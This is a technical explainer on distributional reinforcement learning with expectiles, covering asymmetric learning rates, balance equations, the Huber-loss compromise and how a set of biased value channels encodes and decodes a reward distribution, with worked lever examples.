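# Distributional reinforcement learning with expectiles: how asymmetric learning rates produce optimistic and pessimistic value estimates

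## Value prediction, prediction errors and return distributions

Reinforcement learning studies how an agent (an animal or a computer program) can learn from rewards what to do. Most of its methods predict the average future reward. Distributional methods predict the whole probability distribution of future reward, so the agent learns how likely it is to get a large reward and how likely it is to get nothing. One of several ways to represent this distribution is with expectiles, a kind of asymmetric average, which an agent can learn with a small change to the ordinary learning rule.

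Suppose a lever pays 10 or nothing with equal probability, and two learners see the same long run of payouts, each keeping a running prediction of the next one. When a payout is above its prediction, the first learner moves the prediction 30% of the way up to the payout. When a payout is below, it moves the prediction only 10% of the way down. The second learner has the two percentages swapped. Eventually the first learner's prediction hovers around 7.5 and the second's around 2.5. At 7.5, a payout of 10 raises the prediction by 0.75 (30% of 2.5) and a payout of nothing lowers it by 0.75 (10% of 7.5). Since the two payouts are equally common, these changes cancel on average. Both 7.5 and 2.5 are expectiles of the lever's payouts, and so is the plain average, 5, which is where a learner with equal percentages ends up.

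### Rewards, returns and value

At each step, the agent takes an action, receives a reward and enters a new state. A state is the description of the surroundings available to the agent, such as the picture on the screen of a video game. A reward is a number, which can be zero or negative. The agent's way of choosing actions is its policy, which we assume for now stays fixed. The action, the reward and the new state can each be random.

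The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment on, with later rewards counting for less:

return = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now adds 7.29 to the return. The value of a state, V(s), is the mean return from that state. Neuroscientists sometimes use the word more loosely. *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2020), for example, also uses "value" for predictions of future reward that are not means.

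### The ordinary update

The simplest learner predicts one immediate reward. It holds a prediction V, receives a reward R, and computes the prediction error δ = R − V. Then it corrects part of the error:

V ← V + αδ

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction that it corrects. Lowet, Zheng and colleagues, in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning in the Brain* (2020), trace the rule to Rescorla and Wagner's model of how animals come to associate one stimulus with another. Here are six pulls of the lever, with α = 0.2 and a first prediction of 0:

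| Payout | Prediction before | δ | Prediction after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | +10 | 2.00 |
| 0 | 2.00 | −2.00 | 1.60 |
| 10 | 1.60 | +8.40 | 3.28 |
| 10 | 3.28 | +6.72 | 4.62 |
| 0 | 4.62 | −4.62 | 3.70 |
| 10 | 3.70 | +6.30 | 4.96 |

On average, one update changes V by α times the gap between the mean reward and V. V therefore tends to rise when it is below the mean and fall when it is above, and it stays the same on average only when it equals the mean. With α fixed at 0.2, each pull closes a fifth of the remaining gap on average, so an initial gap of 5 shrinks to about 0.06 after 20 pulls. Individual predictions keep fluctuating because every payout is 5 away from the mean, and they scatter around 5 with a standard deviation of about 1.7. Lowering α to 0.01 cuts that to about 0.35 but makes learning much slower.

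Squared error also explains why the estimate moves toward the mean. Each update is a small step that reduces the squared error on the latest reward, and the mean is the number with the smallest average squared error over the rewards.

### Rewards that lie further ahead

Often the reward comes only after a chain of states. A learner could wait for the end of the chain, add up the rewards and use the full return in place of R. This works, but the learner can't correct its predictions until then, and the return is affected by randomness at every step. Sutton's temporal-difference methods (1988) avoid the wait by comparing each prediction with the next one.

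They rely on a simple fact: the return from now on equals the reward now plus γ times the return from the next state on. Taking means on both sides gives the Bellman equation, V(s) = E[R + γV(S′)], where S′ is the next state and E stands for the mean. So the learner can use r + γV(s′), the reward it just received plus its own discounted estimate for the next state, as a stand-in for the full return. This stand-in is the bootstrap target. The prediction error becomes

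δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

and the update stays as it was.

Suppose state A leads to state B without any reward, and at B the lever pays out and the episode ends. Let γ = 0.9, α = 0.2, and both predictions start at 0. In the first episode the lever pays 10. V(A) stays at 0 because V(B) is still 0 when the agent moves from A to B. V(B) then rises to 2. In the second episode the move from A to B has a target of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so V(A) rises to 0.36 before the lever pays anything in that episode. In the long run V(B) fluctuates around 5 and V(A) around 4.5.

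The target is itself an estimate and may be a bad one. In *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017) borrow a phrase from Sutton and Barto's textbook to say that the agent must "learn a guess from a guess". Lowet and colleagues point out that an update changes the target as well as the prediction, so temporal-difference learning is not true descent on an error. Convergence has been proved for value functions that are linear in their parameters. The method often works well with deep neural networks even where no such proof applies.

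### What the mean leaves out

An ordinary learner ends up with V = 5 for both the lever that gives 10 or nothing and a lever that gives 5 every time, so it can't tell them apart. An animal that needs 4 to get through the night should pull the steady lever, while one that needs 8 should pull the risky one. Lowet and colleagues point out more generally that an animal's needs can change after it has learned, and that a fuller record of outcomes may then help it do better.

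A third lever could pay 10 on 99 pulls out of 100 and lose 490 on the other. Its mean is also 5. Cases like this originally motivated Morimura, Sugiyama and colleagues (2010) to learn return distributions in *Nonparametric Return Distribution Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*. A policy that maximises the expected return may accept rare, very large losses that many people using the method in practice would rather avoid.

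The mean can also be a return that rarely occurs. *Dopamine and temporal difference learning* (Dabney and Kurth-Nelson, 2020) gives the example of a computer-controlled figure jumping over a gap. The figure either lands or falls, so its return distribution has two peaks, and the mean lies between them. Bellemare and colleagues found the same pattern in the game Space Invaders. Three of the available actions fire the laser too early and eventually lose the game. The distributions their program learned for these actions put a good deal of probability on a return of zero, which a mean would average with the returns from games the player survived.

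An agent that only wants the highest average return can choose between actions using their mean returns alone. Predicting the full distribution is worthwhile for such an agent only if it helps the agent learn.

### The distributional Bellman equation

The return distribution of a state is the probability distribution of the return from that state under a fixed policy. Z(s) denotes the random return, and its mean is V(s). The spread of Z(s) comes from chance in the environment and the policy, so more experience doesn't reduce it. For example, the first lever still pays nothing half of the time after a million pulls. The agent's uncertainty about its own estimates, which is easy to confuse with this spread, does shrink with experience.

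Return distributions obey a recursion of their own:

Z(s) =ᴰ R + γZ(S′)

The raised D means that the two sides have the same distribution, though individual samples from them may differ. If we draw a reward and a next state, draw a return from that next state's distribution, discount it and add the reward, the result follows the distribution of the return from the current state. The reward, the next state and the return from the next state are all random.

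For example, suppose state A gives a reward of 1 and leads with equal probability to B or C. The return from B is 0 or 10 with equal probability, and the return from C is always 5. With γ = 0.9, discounting reduces B's returns to 0 and 9 and C's to 4.5, and adding the reward makes them 1, 10 and 5.5. The return from A is therefore 1 with probability ¼, 10 with probability ¼, and 5.5 with probability ½. Its mean is 5.5, which the ordinary Bellman equation also gives from the means alone (1 + 0.9 × 5).

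Bellemare and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy, this recursion uniquely determines the distributions. If we start from any guess at the distributions of all states and repeatedly apply the right-hand side, each pass multiplies the remaining distance from the true distributions by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, about 22 passes cut that distance to a tenth. Distance here means the Wasserstein metric, which in its simplest form is the area between two cumulative distribution curves, measured at the state where that area is largest. The result fails for some other common measures of distance, including the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

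It also fails when the agent can switch to whichever action looks best. In their counterexample, one action always gives a reward of 0, and another gives 1 + ε or −1 + ε with equal chance, for a tiny ε. The second action is better by ε on average. A small error in the estimates can make the first look better, which changes the predicted distribution for the state before the choice from two spikes near 1 and −1 to a single spike at 0. The distribution is then off by about 1, even though the predicted mean is off by only ε.

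### Three ways to represent a distribution

A distribution can have any shape, so a program generally can't store it exactly. Practical methods keep a finite list of numbers for each state, usually in one of three forms. The first is a fixed grid of possible returns, or bins, with a learned probability for each. The second is a set of quantiles. A quantile is the value below which a given share of outcomes falls, so the median is the quantile for a share of one half. The third is a set of expectiles. An expectile is the value at which deviations above it, weighted by τ, balance deviations below it, weighted by 1 − τ, for some τ between 0 and 1.

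At τ = ½ the expectile is the mean. For the lever that pays 10 or nothing, the expectiles at τ = ¼ and τ = ¾ are 2.5 and 7.5, the numbers that the two lopsided learners reached. The lever's quantiles jump from 0 to 10 as the share passes one half. A quantile depends only on how many outcomes lie on each side of it, while an expectile also depends on how far away they are.

### Where the methods came from

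Expectiles come from econometrics. In *Asymmetric Least Squares Estimation and Testing*, Powell and Newey (1987) fitted regression lines by least squares with different weights for errors above and below the line. They offered this method as a counterpart to the quantile regression in Bassett and Koenker's *Regression Quantiles* (1978), with similar properties but much simpler calculations. Statisticians still compare the two methods. According to *An Efficient Hybrid Approach of Quantile and Expectile Regression* (2025), expectiles take less computation and give smoother estimates that make better use of the data.

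Researchers studying sequential decisions began working on the distribution of returns in the 1970s and 1980s, but methods for learning it came later. Morimura and colleagues stored a set of equally weighted points for each state and learned by replacing a random point with the latest reward plus γ times a random point from the next state. A companion paper, *Parametric Return Density Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* (Morimura, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2012), instead fits a bell curve or a similar simple shape. With the bell curve, the mean follows the ordinary temporal-difference update (up to a factor of 1/γ), and a second update adjusts the spread.

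Bellemare and colleagues argued in 2017 that the return distribution was worth learning for its own sake, and built a program called C51, named after its 51 bins. On 57 Atari games, C51 reached a median score of 178% of a human baseline, compared with 79% for DQN, the standard deep-learning agent that it modified. The mean scores were 701% and 228%, but the median is the safer figure because a single game can distort the mean. Bellemare and colleagues had first reported a mean of 1010% for C51, and the whole difference came from test episodes that ran too long in one game. Correcting this did not change the median.

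C51 still picks the action with the highest mean, so the objection about agents that only maximize average return applies to it, but its scores are evidence that learning a distribution helps. It is less clear why. Bellemare and colleagues suggested several reasons, including that the extra predictions give the network more to learn from and make the learning targets more stable. Dabney and Kurth-Nelson also favoured the richer training signal as an explanation, but in 2020 they still described the question as an active topic of research.

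Discounting and adding a reward moves the possible returns off C51's fixed grid, so C51 has to divide their probabilities among the nearest bins. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) instead fixes the probabilities and lets the locations move, so that the locations become quantiles. This also removes the need to choose the range of returns in advance. The paper's agent raised the median score to 211%.

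Rowland, Dadashi and colleagues (2019) introduced expectiles in *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*. Because reinforcement learning aims at high mean returns, they guessed that statistics which generalise the mean, as expectiles do, might suit it better than quantiles, but simply replacing quantiles with expectiles did not work. Bellemare, Dabney and Rowland (2023) collected the theory in a textbook, *Distributional Reinforcement Learning*. Dabney and colleagues had already applied the idea to neuroscience in 2020, proposing that dopamine neurons in the mouse brain carry a range of optimistic and pessimistic predictions of this kind.

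## How unequal learning rates bias a single value estimate

A channel is one value estimate together with the prediction error that trains it. The ordinary learner is a channel with one learning rate, while the two lopsided learners in the lever example each had two. The value a channel settles at depends on the ratio of its two rates and on the distribution of rewards, and it is simple to calculate when the reward is immediate.

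### The two-rate rule and its resting point

Write α⁺ for the learning rate that applies to positive prediction errors and α⁻ for the one that applies to negative errors. The prediction error is δ = R − V as before, and the update is

V ← V + α⁺δ if δ > 0

V ← V + α⁻δ if δ ≤ 0

Let (x)⁺ stand for x when x is positive and for 0 otherwise. Then E[(R − V)⁺] is the average excess of the rewards over V, with every reward below V counting as 0, and E[(V − R)⁺] is the average shortfall. One update changes V on average by α⁺ times the average excess minus α⁻ times the average shortfall. As V rises, the excess shrinks and the shortfall grows, so V tends to rise when it is low and fall when it is high. It stays put on average at the point where

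α⁺ · E[(R − V)⁺] = α⁻ · E[(V − R)⁺]

With equal rates, the average excess must equal the average shortfall, which happens when V is the mean. If α⁺ is three times α⁻, the average shortfall must be three times the average excess, so V is above the mean.

Only the ratio of the rates matters here. Dividing both sides by α⁺ + α⁻ gives

τ · E[(R − V)⁺] = (1 − τ) · E[(V − R)⁺], where τ = α⁺/(α⁺ + α⁻)

This equation defines the τ-expectile, so the channel settles at the expectile for its own asymmetry τ, which is 0.75 for the learner with rates of 30% and 10%. Taggart (2021) notes in *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* that the equation has exactly one solution for any distribution with a finite mean.

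### The loss that the rule reduces

The mean is the number with the smallest average squared error. The τ-expectile has the same property for a lopsided squared error:

loss = τ(R − V)² if R > V

loss = (1 − τ)(R − V)² if R ≤ V

With τ = 0.8, a reward 2 above the prediction gives a loss of 3.2, while a reward 2 below it gives a loss of 0.8. Because predicting too low is penalized more, the prediction that minimizes the average loss is above the mean. The slope of the average loss with respect to V is −2τE[(R − V)⁺] + 2(1 − τ)E[(V − R)⁺]. Setting it to zero gives the balance equation again, so the minimizer is the expectile. Powell and Newey used this asymmetric loss to fit their regression lines.

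Lowet and colleagues argue in the opposite direction, starting from the loss. After each reward, they move V a small step down the slope of the loss on that reward alone. They use half the loss so that the factor of 2 in its derivative cancels. With a step size α, the update is ατδ for positive errors and α(1 − τ)δ for negative ones. This is the two-rate rule with α⁺ = ατ and α⁻ = α(1 − τ).

### Rewards that either come or don't

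Suppose the reward is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. V ends up somewhere between 0 and 1, so the average excess is p(1 − V) and the average shortfall is (1 − p)V. Solving the balance equation gives

V = τp / (τp + (1 − τ)(1 − p))

In terms of odds, the formula becomes V/(1 − V) = (α⁺/α⁻) × p/(1 − p), where p/(1 − p) is the true odds of a reward. A channel that learns four times as fast from rewards as from their absence therefore predicts as if the odds of a reward were four times their true value. When p is one half, V equals τ.

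| Chance of reward | V at τ = 0.2 | V at τ = 0.5 | V at τ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The bias is greatest for rewards of intermediate probability. At τ = 0.8, it peaks when the chance of reward is one third, where V is two thirds, and it disappears when the reward is certain or impossible. The bias can't be determined from a single estimate, however. V = 0.8 could come from a channel with τ = 0.8 and an even chance of reward, or from an unbiased channel with an 80% chance.

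When rewards are all-or-nothing, every reward produces a positive error and every omission a negative one, whatever the value of V. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Understanding Learning and Choice Under Uncertainty* (2025) therefore writes the rule with one learning rate for rewarded trials and another for unrewarded trials. This doesn't work with three or more reward sizes, because the sign of the error can then depend on the channel.

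### A reward of 0, 4 or 10

Take a reward that is 0, 4 or 10 with equal chance. Its mean is 4.67. To find an expectile by hand, guess which rewards are above it, solve the balance equation, and check the guess. For τ = 0.2, guess that V is between 0 and 4. The rewards above V are then 4 and 10, and the balance equation (multiplied by 3) is

0.2 × [(4 − V) + (10 − V)] = 0.8 × V

This gives V = 2.8/1.2 = 2.33, which is between 0 and 4 as we guessed. For τ = 0.8, guess that V is between 4 and 10. Then 0.8 × (10 − V) = 0.2 × [V + (V − 4)], and V = 8.8/1.2 = 7.33. Here are the prediction errors of three channels that have settled:

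| τ | V | δ after a reward of 0 | δ after 4 | δ after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.33 | −2.33 | +1.67 | +7.67 |
| 0.5 | 4.67 | −4.67 | −0.67 | +5.33 |
| 0.8 | 7.33 | −7.33 | −3.33 | +2.67 |

A reward of 4 produces a positive prediction error in the channel with τ = 0.2 and a negative one in the other two. The error changes sign at τ = 0.4, where the expectile is exactly 4. An ordinary learner has a single prediction of 4.67, so every reward of 4 produces an error of −0.67.

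### Bias and speed

The ratio of the two learning rates determines where the estimate settles, while their size determines how fast it gets there and how much it fluctuates afterwards. A slow channel with rates of 0.08 and 0.02 and a fast channel with rates of 0.4 and 0.1 both have τ = 0.8, so with rewards of 0, 4 and 10, both settle around 7.33. While V is between 4 and 10, each reward closes on average 4% of the remaining gap in the slow channel and 20% in the fast one, so halving the gap takes about 17 rewards in the slow channel and about 3 in the fast one. The estimates then fluctuate around 7.33 with a standard deviation of about 0.55 in the slow channel and 1.3 in the fast one. An unbiased learner would predict the mean, which is only 2.67 below 7.33, so the fast channel's estimate often moves a good part of the way towards that prediction.

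It can help to learn faster when rewards are changing and slower when they are stable. Lowet and colleagues point out that a separate signal could adjust the speed of learning by scaling both learning rates by the same factor, which leaves their ratio, and therefore the expectile, unchanged.

The asymmetry does affect how quickly a channel responds to a drop or a rise in reward. Suppose the lever stops paying. Every error is now negative, so only α⁻ matters. In the slow channel with τ = 0.8, the prediction falls by 2% on each pull and takes about 34 pulls to halve. With the rates swapped, so that τ = 0.2, it falls by 8% on each pull and takes about 8 pulls to halve. If two channels' rates add up to the same total, the more optimistic channel adjusts more slowly to a drop in reward and more quickly to a rise.

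### Does the estimate converge?

The balance equation shows where V stays put on average, but it does not by itself show that V ends up there. Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues (2026), in *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles*, prove that it does, under certain conditions. Their interest in the rule comes from economics, where expectiles describe people who dislike disappointment. The rewards must be independent draws from one distribution, and they must be bounded, so that no reward can be larger than some fixed size. The ratio α⁻/α⁺ stays fixed, while α⁺ may change from one reward to the next. Writing α⁺ₜ for its value at reward t, the theorem requires that

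α⁺ₜ > 0, Σ α⁺ₜ = ∞ and Σ (α⁺ₜ)² < ∞

V then converges to the expectile with probability 1, from any starting value. The first sum has to be infinite because otherwise the steps could shrink too quickly for V to reach the expectile from a distant starting value. The second has to be finite so that the random part of the updates dies out. The schedule α⁺ₜ = α₀T/(T + t) satisfies both conditions. With α₀ = 0.1 and T = 100, the rate starts at 0.1, falls to 0.05 after 100 rewards and reaches 0.01 after 900.

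The theorem does not cover bootstrap targets, which change as the agent learns and so are not independent draws from one distribution. It also excludes constant rates, since the sum of their squares is infinite. A learner in a changing world needs rates that don't shrink to zero, or it would eventually stop responding to change.

*Limit Theory for Online Expectile Estimation under Short and Long Range Dependence* (Lee, Zummo and Wu, 2026) shows that when both learning rates are constant and below 1, the starting value quickly stops mattering. If two copies of a channel start from different predictions and receive the same rewards, each reward shrinks the difference between them by at least a fraction equal to the smaller rate. With rates of 0.08 and 0.02, less than 2% of the difference is left after 200 rewards. This holds even if the rewards are correlated, provided their statistics don't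 change over time.

The estimate never stops fluctuating, however. For small rates, the size of the fluctuations is proportional to the square root of the rates, so cutting both rates to a quarter halves their size. Lee and colleagues prove this for rewards that vary continuously and whose correlations die out fast enough. When correlations fade very slowly, lower rates help less, because long runs of good or bad rewards shift the estimate and a slower learner averages them out only partly. In one such simulation, cutting the rates to a quarter halved the average squared error, which would have fallen to a quarter if the correlations had died out fast enough.

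Constant rates can also shift the average of the estimate slightly away from the expectile, unless τ = 0.5. The shift comes from rewards that fall between the expectile and the current estimate. Suppose a run of low rewards has taken the channel with τ = 0.8 from 7.33 down to 3.5. A reward of 4 is now above the prediction, so the channel applies its large rate instead of the usual small one, which raises the estimate more. With independent rewards, this effect always raises optimistic estimates and lowers pessimistic ones, so constant rates exaggerate the bias a little. But with all-or-nothing rewards, V never crosses either outcome, so its long-run average is exactly the expectile.

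### Learning from the sign of the error alone

A cruder rule ignores the size of the error. It raises V by a fixed step α⁺ after any positive error and lowers it by a fixed step α⁻ after any negative one. Large and small surprises now have the same effect, so the estimate balances when

α⁺ · P(R > V) = α⁻ · P(R ≤ V)

The estimate V settles where a share τ of the rewards is at or below it, which makes V the τ-quantile. In the supplement to their dopamine paper, Dabney and colleagues give the example of upward steps of 3 and downward steps of 1. The estimate then settles at the upper quartile, where negative errors are three times as common as positive ones.

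For the reward of 0, 4 or 10, sign-only channels with τ = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 settle on the actual rewards 0, 4 and 10, while the expectiles 2.33, 4.67 and 7.33 lie between rewards and closer to the mean. If the top reward rises from 10 to 40, the sign-only channels with τ = 0.2 and 0.5 stay at 0 and 4. The expectile at τ = 0.2 rises from 2.33 to 6.22, so a reward of 4 now falls below even this pessimistic channel's estimate. This sensitivity to distant rewards is useful if the size of rare large rewards matters, but a nuisance if some of the large values are measurement errors.

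Quantiles can also be ambiguous. For the lever that pays 10 or nothing with equal chance, every number between 0 and 10 is a median. A sign-only channel with equal steps therefore moves randomly within that range, while the two-rate rule with equal rates settles around 5.

### The Huber loss

Another drawback of the sign-only rule is that its steps do not shrink as the error approaches zero. Dabney and colleagues therefore also tried a compromise, the Huber loss, in their 2017 paper on quantile regression. This loss is quadratic for errors up to some size κ and linear beyond it. The corresponding update uses the actual error when it is between −κ and κ, and treats errors above κ as κ and errors below −κ as −κ. As before, α⁺ or α⁻ then multiplies the result.

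Taggart describes a use for the ordinary, symmetric Huber loss at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology. The bureau's team wanted a score that ranks five temperature errors of 1°C as better than four perfect forecasts and one error of 4°C, and ranks errors of 9°C and 0°C as better than errors of 8°C and 4°C. Absolute error gets the first comparison wrong and squared error gets the second wrong, but the Huber loss with κ = 3 gets both right.

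With unequal weights, the Huber loss leads to a value between a quantile and an expectile. Taggart proves that this value approaches the quantile as κ shrinks to zero and the expectile as κ grows without limit. For the reward of 0, 4 or 10, the resting points are:

| τ | Sign only | κ = 1 | κ = 4 | Full error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.33 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.67 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 9.5 | 8 | 7.33 |

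Whether κ is large depends on the units of reward. If we divide the rewards by 10, so that they are 0, 0.4 and 1, no error within that range exceeds 1, and a channel with κ = 1 learns exact expectiles. The Atari agent in the 2020 paper by Dabney and colleagues used κ = 1, so its 200 predictions per action resembled quantiles where errors were large and expectiles where they were small. In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Dual Expectile-Quantile Regression*, Jullien and colleagues (2023) object that agents trained with this loss perform well but lose the guarantee that they learn the return distribution, because the earlier proofs assumed the sign-only rule.

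### What "optimistic" means

Dabney and colleagues call a prediction optimistic if it is above the mean return and pessimistic if it is below. They stress that an optimistic prediction corresponds to a particularly good outcome that is still possible. The two-rate rule ensures this because if V were above the best possible reward, every error would be negative and V would fall. *Towards Efficient and Expressive Offline RL via Flow-Anchored Noise-conditioned Q-Learning* (2026) proves that expectiles never decrease as τ increases and approach the best possible outcome as τ approaches 1. In the running example, the expectile at τ = 0.99 is 9.84.

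An optimistic channel's bias depends on how much outcomes vary, so it is not a fixed amount or percentage added to the mean. *Beyond the Average View of Dopamine* (Langdon and Daw, 2020) illustrates this with a group of friends who each keep a running estimate of the temperature in July. Some react most to days that are hotter than they expected, and others to days that are colder. If the temperature varies, the first group's estimates end up too warm and the second group's too cold. If every day is equally warm, they all reach the same estimate.

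The bias depends on the spread of the rewards, not their level. Adding 100 to each reward in the running example raises all three estimates by 100, so the optimistic channel is still 2.67 above the mean. Doubling the rewards doubles this distance to 5.33. Bellini and colleagues list both as general properties of expectiles.

Optimism in this sense concerns chance in the world. Researchers who study exploration often recommend a different kind, "optimism in the face of uncertainty", which means that an agent should assign high values to actions it has not tried enough, so that it tries them. This optimism concerns what the agent doesn't know, and it should fade as the agent learns. According to *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), distributional reinforcement learning models the randomness of returns, while Bayesian reinforcement learning models the agent's uncertainty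 about their mean.

An agent can choose badly if it confuses variation in payouts with uncertainty about their mean. Suppose it has pulled two levers a million times each. One pays 10 or nothing with equal chance, and the other always pays 6. Thompson sampling, a common exploration method, draws a plausible mean for each lever and picks the lever with the higher draw. If the agent draws from the distribution of payouts instead, the risky lever has the higher draw half of the time. The agent therefore keeps choosing it on half of its pulls, which lowers the average payout by 0.5 per pull, although there is nothing left to learn. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband et al., 2018) proves that this mistake can lead to arbitrarily bad decisions.

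Uncertainty from chance and uncertainty from ignorance are hard to separate during learning. Mavrin and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration*, point out that a learned distribution reflects only chance in the limit, and that before then it also contains errors in the agent's estimates. They use this to guide exploration, giving their agent a bonus based on the upper quantiles. But the spread between channels is not a reliable measure of ignorance. If three channels with τ = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 all start at 0, their spread is zero before the first reward, just as it would be after long experience of a lever that never gives a reward.

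## How a set of biased estimates represents a whole reward distribution

When the reward is 0, 4 or 10 with equal chance, channels with τ = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 settle around 2.33, 4.67 and 7.33. These three values only partly determine the reward distribution, but a full set of channels, one for every τ between 0 and 1, determines it completely.

### The expectile curve

Plotting each channel's settled value against its τ gives the expectile curve. In the running example, the balance equation gives one formula for values up to 4 and another for values above:

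V = 14τ/(1 + τ) for τ ≤ 0.4

V = (4 + 6τ)/(2 − τ) for τ ≥ 0.4

The expectile curve climbs from 0 to 10 as τ goes from 0 to 1. *Expectile Asymptotics* (Holzmann and Klar, 2015) proves that the curve is continuous and has no flat stretches for any varying reward with a finite mean. *Estimation risk in conditional expectiles* (2026) points out that the quantile curve has no such guarantee. For this reward, the quantile curve stays at 0 until τ = 1/3, jumps to 4, and jumps again to 10 at τ = 2/3. On the expectile curve, the reward of 4 produces only a slight bend at τ = 0.4, where the slope drops from about 7.1 to 6.25.

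### From the curve back to the probabilities

Let D(x) be the average distance between the reward and some number x. It equals the average excess over x plus the average shortfall below x. If x is the τ-expectile, the balance equation makes the shortfall a share τ of this total and the excess a share 1 − τ. The excess minus the shortfall is always μ − x, where μ is the mean reward. Together these facts give

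D(x) = (x − μ)/(2τ − 1)

For the channel with τ = 0.2, this is (2.33 − 4.67)/(−0.6) = 3.89, which is the average of the distances 2.33, 1.67 and 7.67 from its value to the three rewards. At τ = 0.5 the formula becomes 0/0, but D has no jumps, so the values on either side determine its value there.

The slope of D then gives the cumulative distribution function F, where F(x) is the probability that the reward is at most x. Raising x slightly moves it further from the rewards below it and closer to the rewards above it, so D changes at the rate 2F(x) − 1. In the example, D falls by 1/3 per unit between 0 and 4 and rises by 1/3 per unit between 4 and 10. F is therefore 1/3 on the first stretch and 2/3 on the second, and the jump of 1/3 at x = 4 is the probability of a reward of 4. Lu and Song (2026) use this argument in *Tuning-Free Tests for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity via Expectile Processes*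 to prove that two distributions with finite means and the same expectile curve must be identical.

Jones (1994), in *Expectiles and M-quantiles are quantiles*, found another link between the two curves. The expectiles of a distribution are the ordinary quantiles of a second, transformed distribution. Daouia, Stupfler and Usseglio-Carleve (2023), in *An expectile computation cookbook*, give its cumulative distribution function, which simplifies to

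G(x) = average shortfall at x / (average shortfall at x + average excess at x)

F(x) is the share of outcomes at or below x, and G(x) is the share of the total distance from x that those outcomes account for. At x = 4 in the running example, the shortfall is 4/3 and the excess is 2, so G(4) = (4/3) / (4/3 + 2) = 0.4, which is the τ of the channel that settles on 4.

The transformed distribution can look very different from the original. For the lever that pays 10 or nothing, the shortfall at x is x/2 and the excess is (10 − x)/2, so G(x) = x/10, which describes a payout spread evenly between 0 and 10. Reading the lever's expectiles as quantiles would therefore suggest that it pays between 4 and 6 a fifth of the time, when it never does. Rowland and colleagues warn more generally that an expectile summarises a distribution and need not resemble a typical outcome. Mistaking expectiles for quantiles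 does more damage when a learner builds its targets from its own estimates, as it must when rewards lie many steps ahead.

### Decoding a few channels

A real population has finitely many channels, so it gives only some points on the curve. The next step is to construct a distribution that has the given expectiles, which Rowland and colleagues call imputation. Each channel contributes one balance equation, in which τ and V are known and the distribution is unknown.

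The easiest case is one where the decoder already knows which rewards are possible. Suppose it knows that they are 0, 4 and 10, but not their probabilities p₀, p₄ and p₁₀. It has the channels with τ = 0.2 and τ = 0.8, whose exact values are 7/3 and 22/3. The balance equations are

0.2 × (5/3 · p₄ + 23/3 · p₁₀) = 0.8 × 7/3 · p₀

0.8 × 8/3 · p₁₀ = 0.2 × (22/3 · p₀ + 10/3 · p₄)

Multiplying both by 15 clears the fractions:

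5p₄ + 23p₁₀ = 28p₀

32p₁₀ = 22p₀ + 10p₄

The first equation gives 10p₄ = 56p₀ − 46p₁₀. Substituting this into the second gives 78p₁₀ = 78p₀, so p₁₀ = p₀, and then p₄ = p₀ as well. Since the probabilities add up to 1, each is one third.

Usually the decoder doesn't know the possible rewards. Rowland and colleagues then use a fixed number of sample points, each with the same probability, and adjust their positions. For any placement of the points, each channel has a violation, the amount by which its balance equation fails:

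violation = τ × (average excess of the points over V) − (1 − τ) × (average shortfall of the points below V)

A root-finding routine searches for positions at which every violation is zero. Alternatively, the decoder can minimise the sum of the squared violations, which gives an answer even when the channels are inconsistent and no exact solution exists. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) applies the method to 20 simulated channels, decoding them into 20 points at several stages of learning.

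The minimisation isn't convex in general when the unknowns are positions, although Rowland and colleagues describe it as convex. Convexity would guarantee that a search can't get stuck at a poor solution. Take one channel with τ = 0.8 and V = 0, and three points. The positions −8, 1, 1 satisfy its equation exactly, and so do −1, −1, 0.5. If the problem were convex, their average, −4.5, 0, 0.75, would also be a solution, but there the weighted shortfall is 1.5 times the weighted excess. The problem becomes convex if the decoder fixes a grid of possible rewards and solves for their probabilities, because the equations are then linear, as in the example with 0, 4 and 10.

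Decoding expectiles once takes little computation, but a learning agent may have to do it at every update, and Jullien and colleagues found that this made training extremely slow. With quantiles, the decoder has nothing to solve. If the channels' τ values are evenly spaced, it only has to give each quantile the same probability.

### What a few channels leave open

Two channels don't determine three unknown positions. With τ = 0.2 at 7/3 and τ = 0.8 at 22/3, the points

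t, 4 − 5t, 10 + t

satisfy both equations for any t between −2/3 and 1/3. With t = 0 they are the true rewards, but t = 0.2 gives 0.2, 3 and 10.2, which fit equally well. Adding the channel with τ = 0.5 fixes the mean at 14/3 and forces t to be 0.

That answer depends on the assumption of three equally likely points. If we replace the reward of 4 with rewards of 3 and 5, each half as likely as the 4 was, all three channels keep the same values. An expectile depends only on how much probability lies on each side of it and on the mean outcome on each side. We can therefore rearrange the probability between two neighbouring expectiles without changing any channel's value, as long as the total probability and the mean outcome within that gap stay the same.

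The range above the most optimistic channel's value has no upper limit, so it can hide much larger changes. Suppose the reward of 10 is replaced by one that is usually 8 but occasionally 1,000, with an average that is still 10. A reward of 1,000 then comes about once in 1,500 rewards, and the three channels still settle on 2.33, 4.67 and 7.33. A channel with τ = 0.99 would reveal the change, because its value would rise from 9.84 to about 66. Detecting rare extremes therefore requires channels with τ very close to 0 or 1.

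When several distributions fit the same set of expectiles, the decoder's assumptions and starting point determine which one it returns. Dabney and colleagues show several such solutions, along with their average. The balance equations are linear in the probabilities, so any mixture of distributions that fit exactly, including their average, also fits exactly. But the average is no more certain to be the true distribution than any of the individual solutions.

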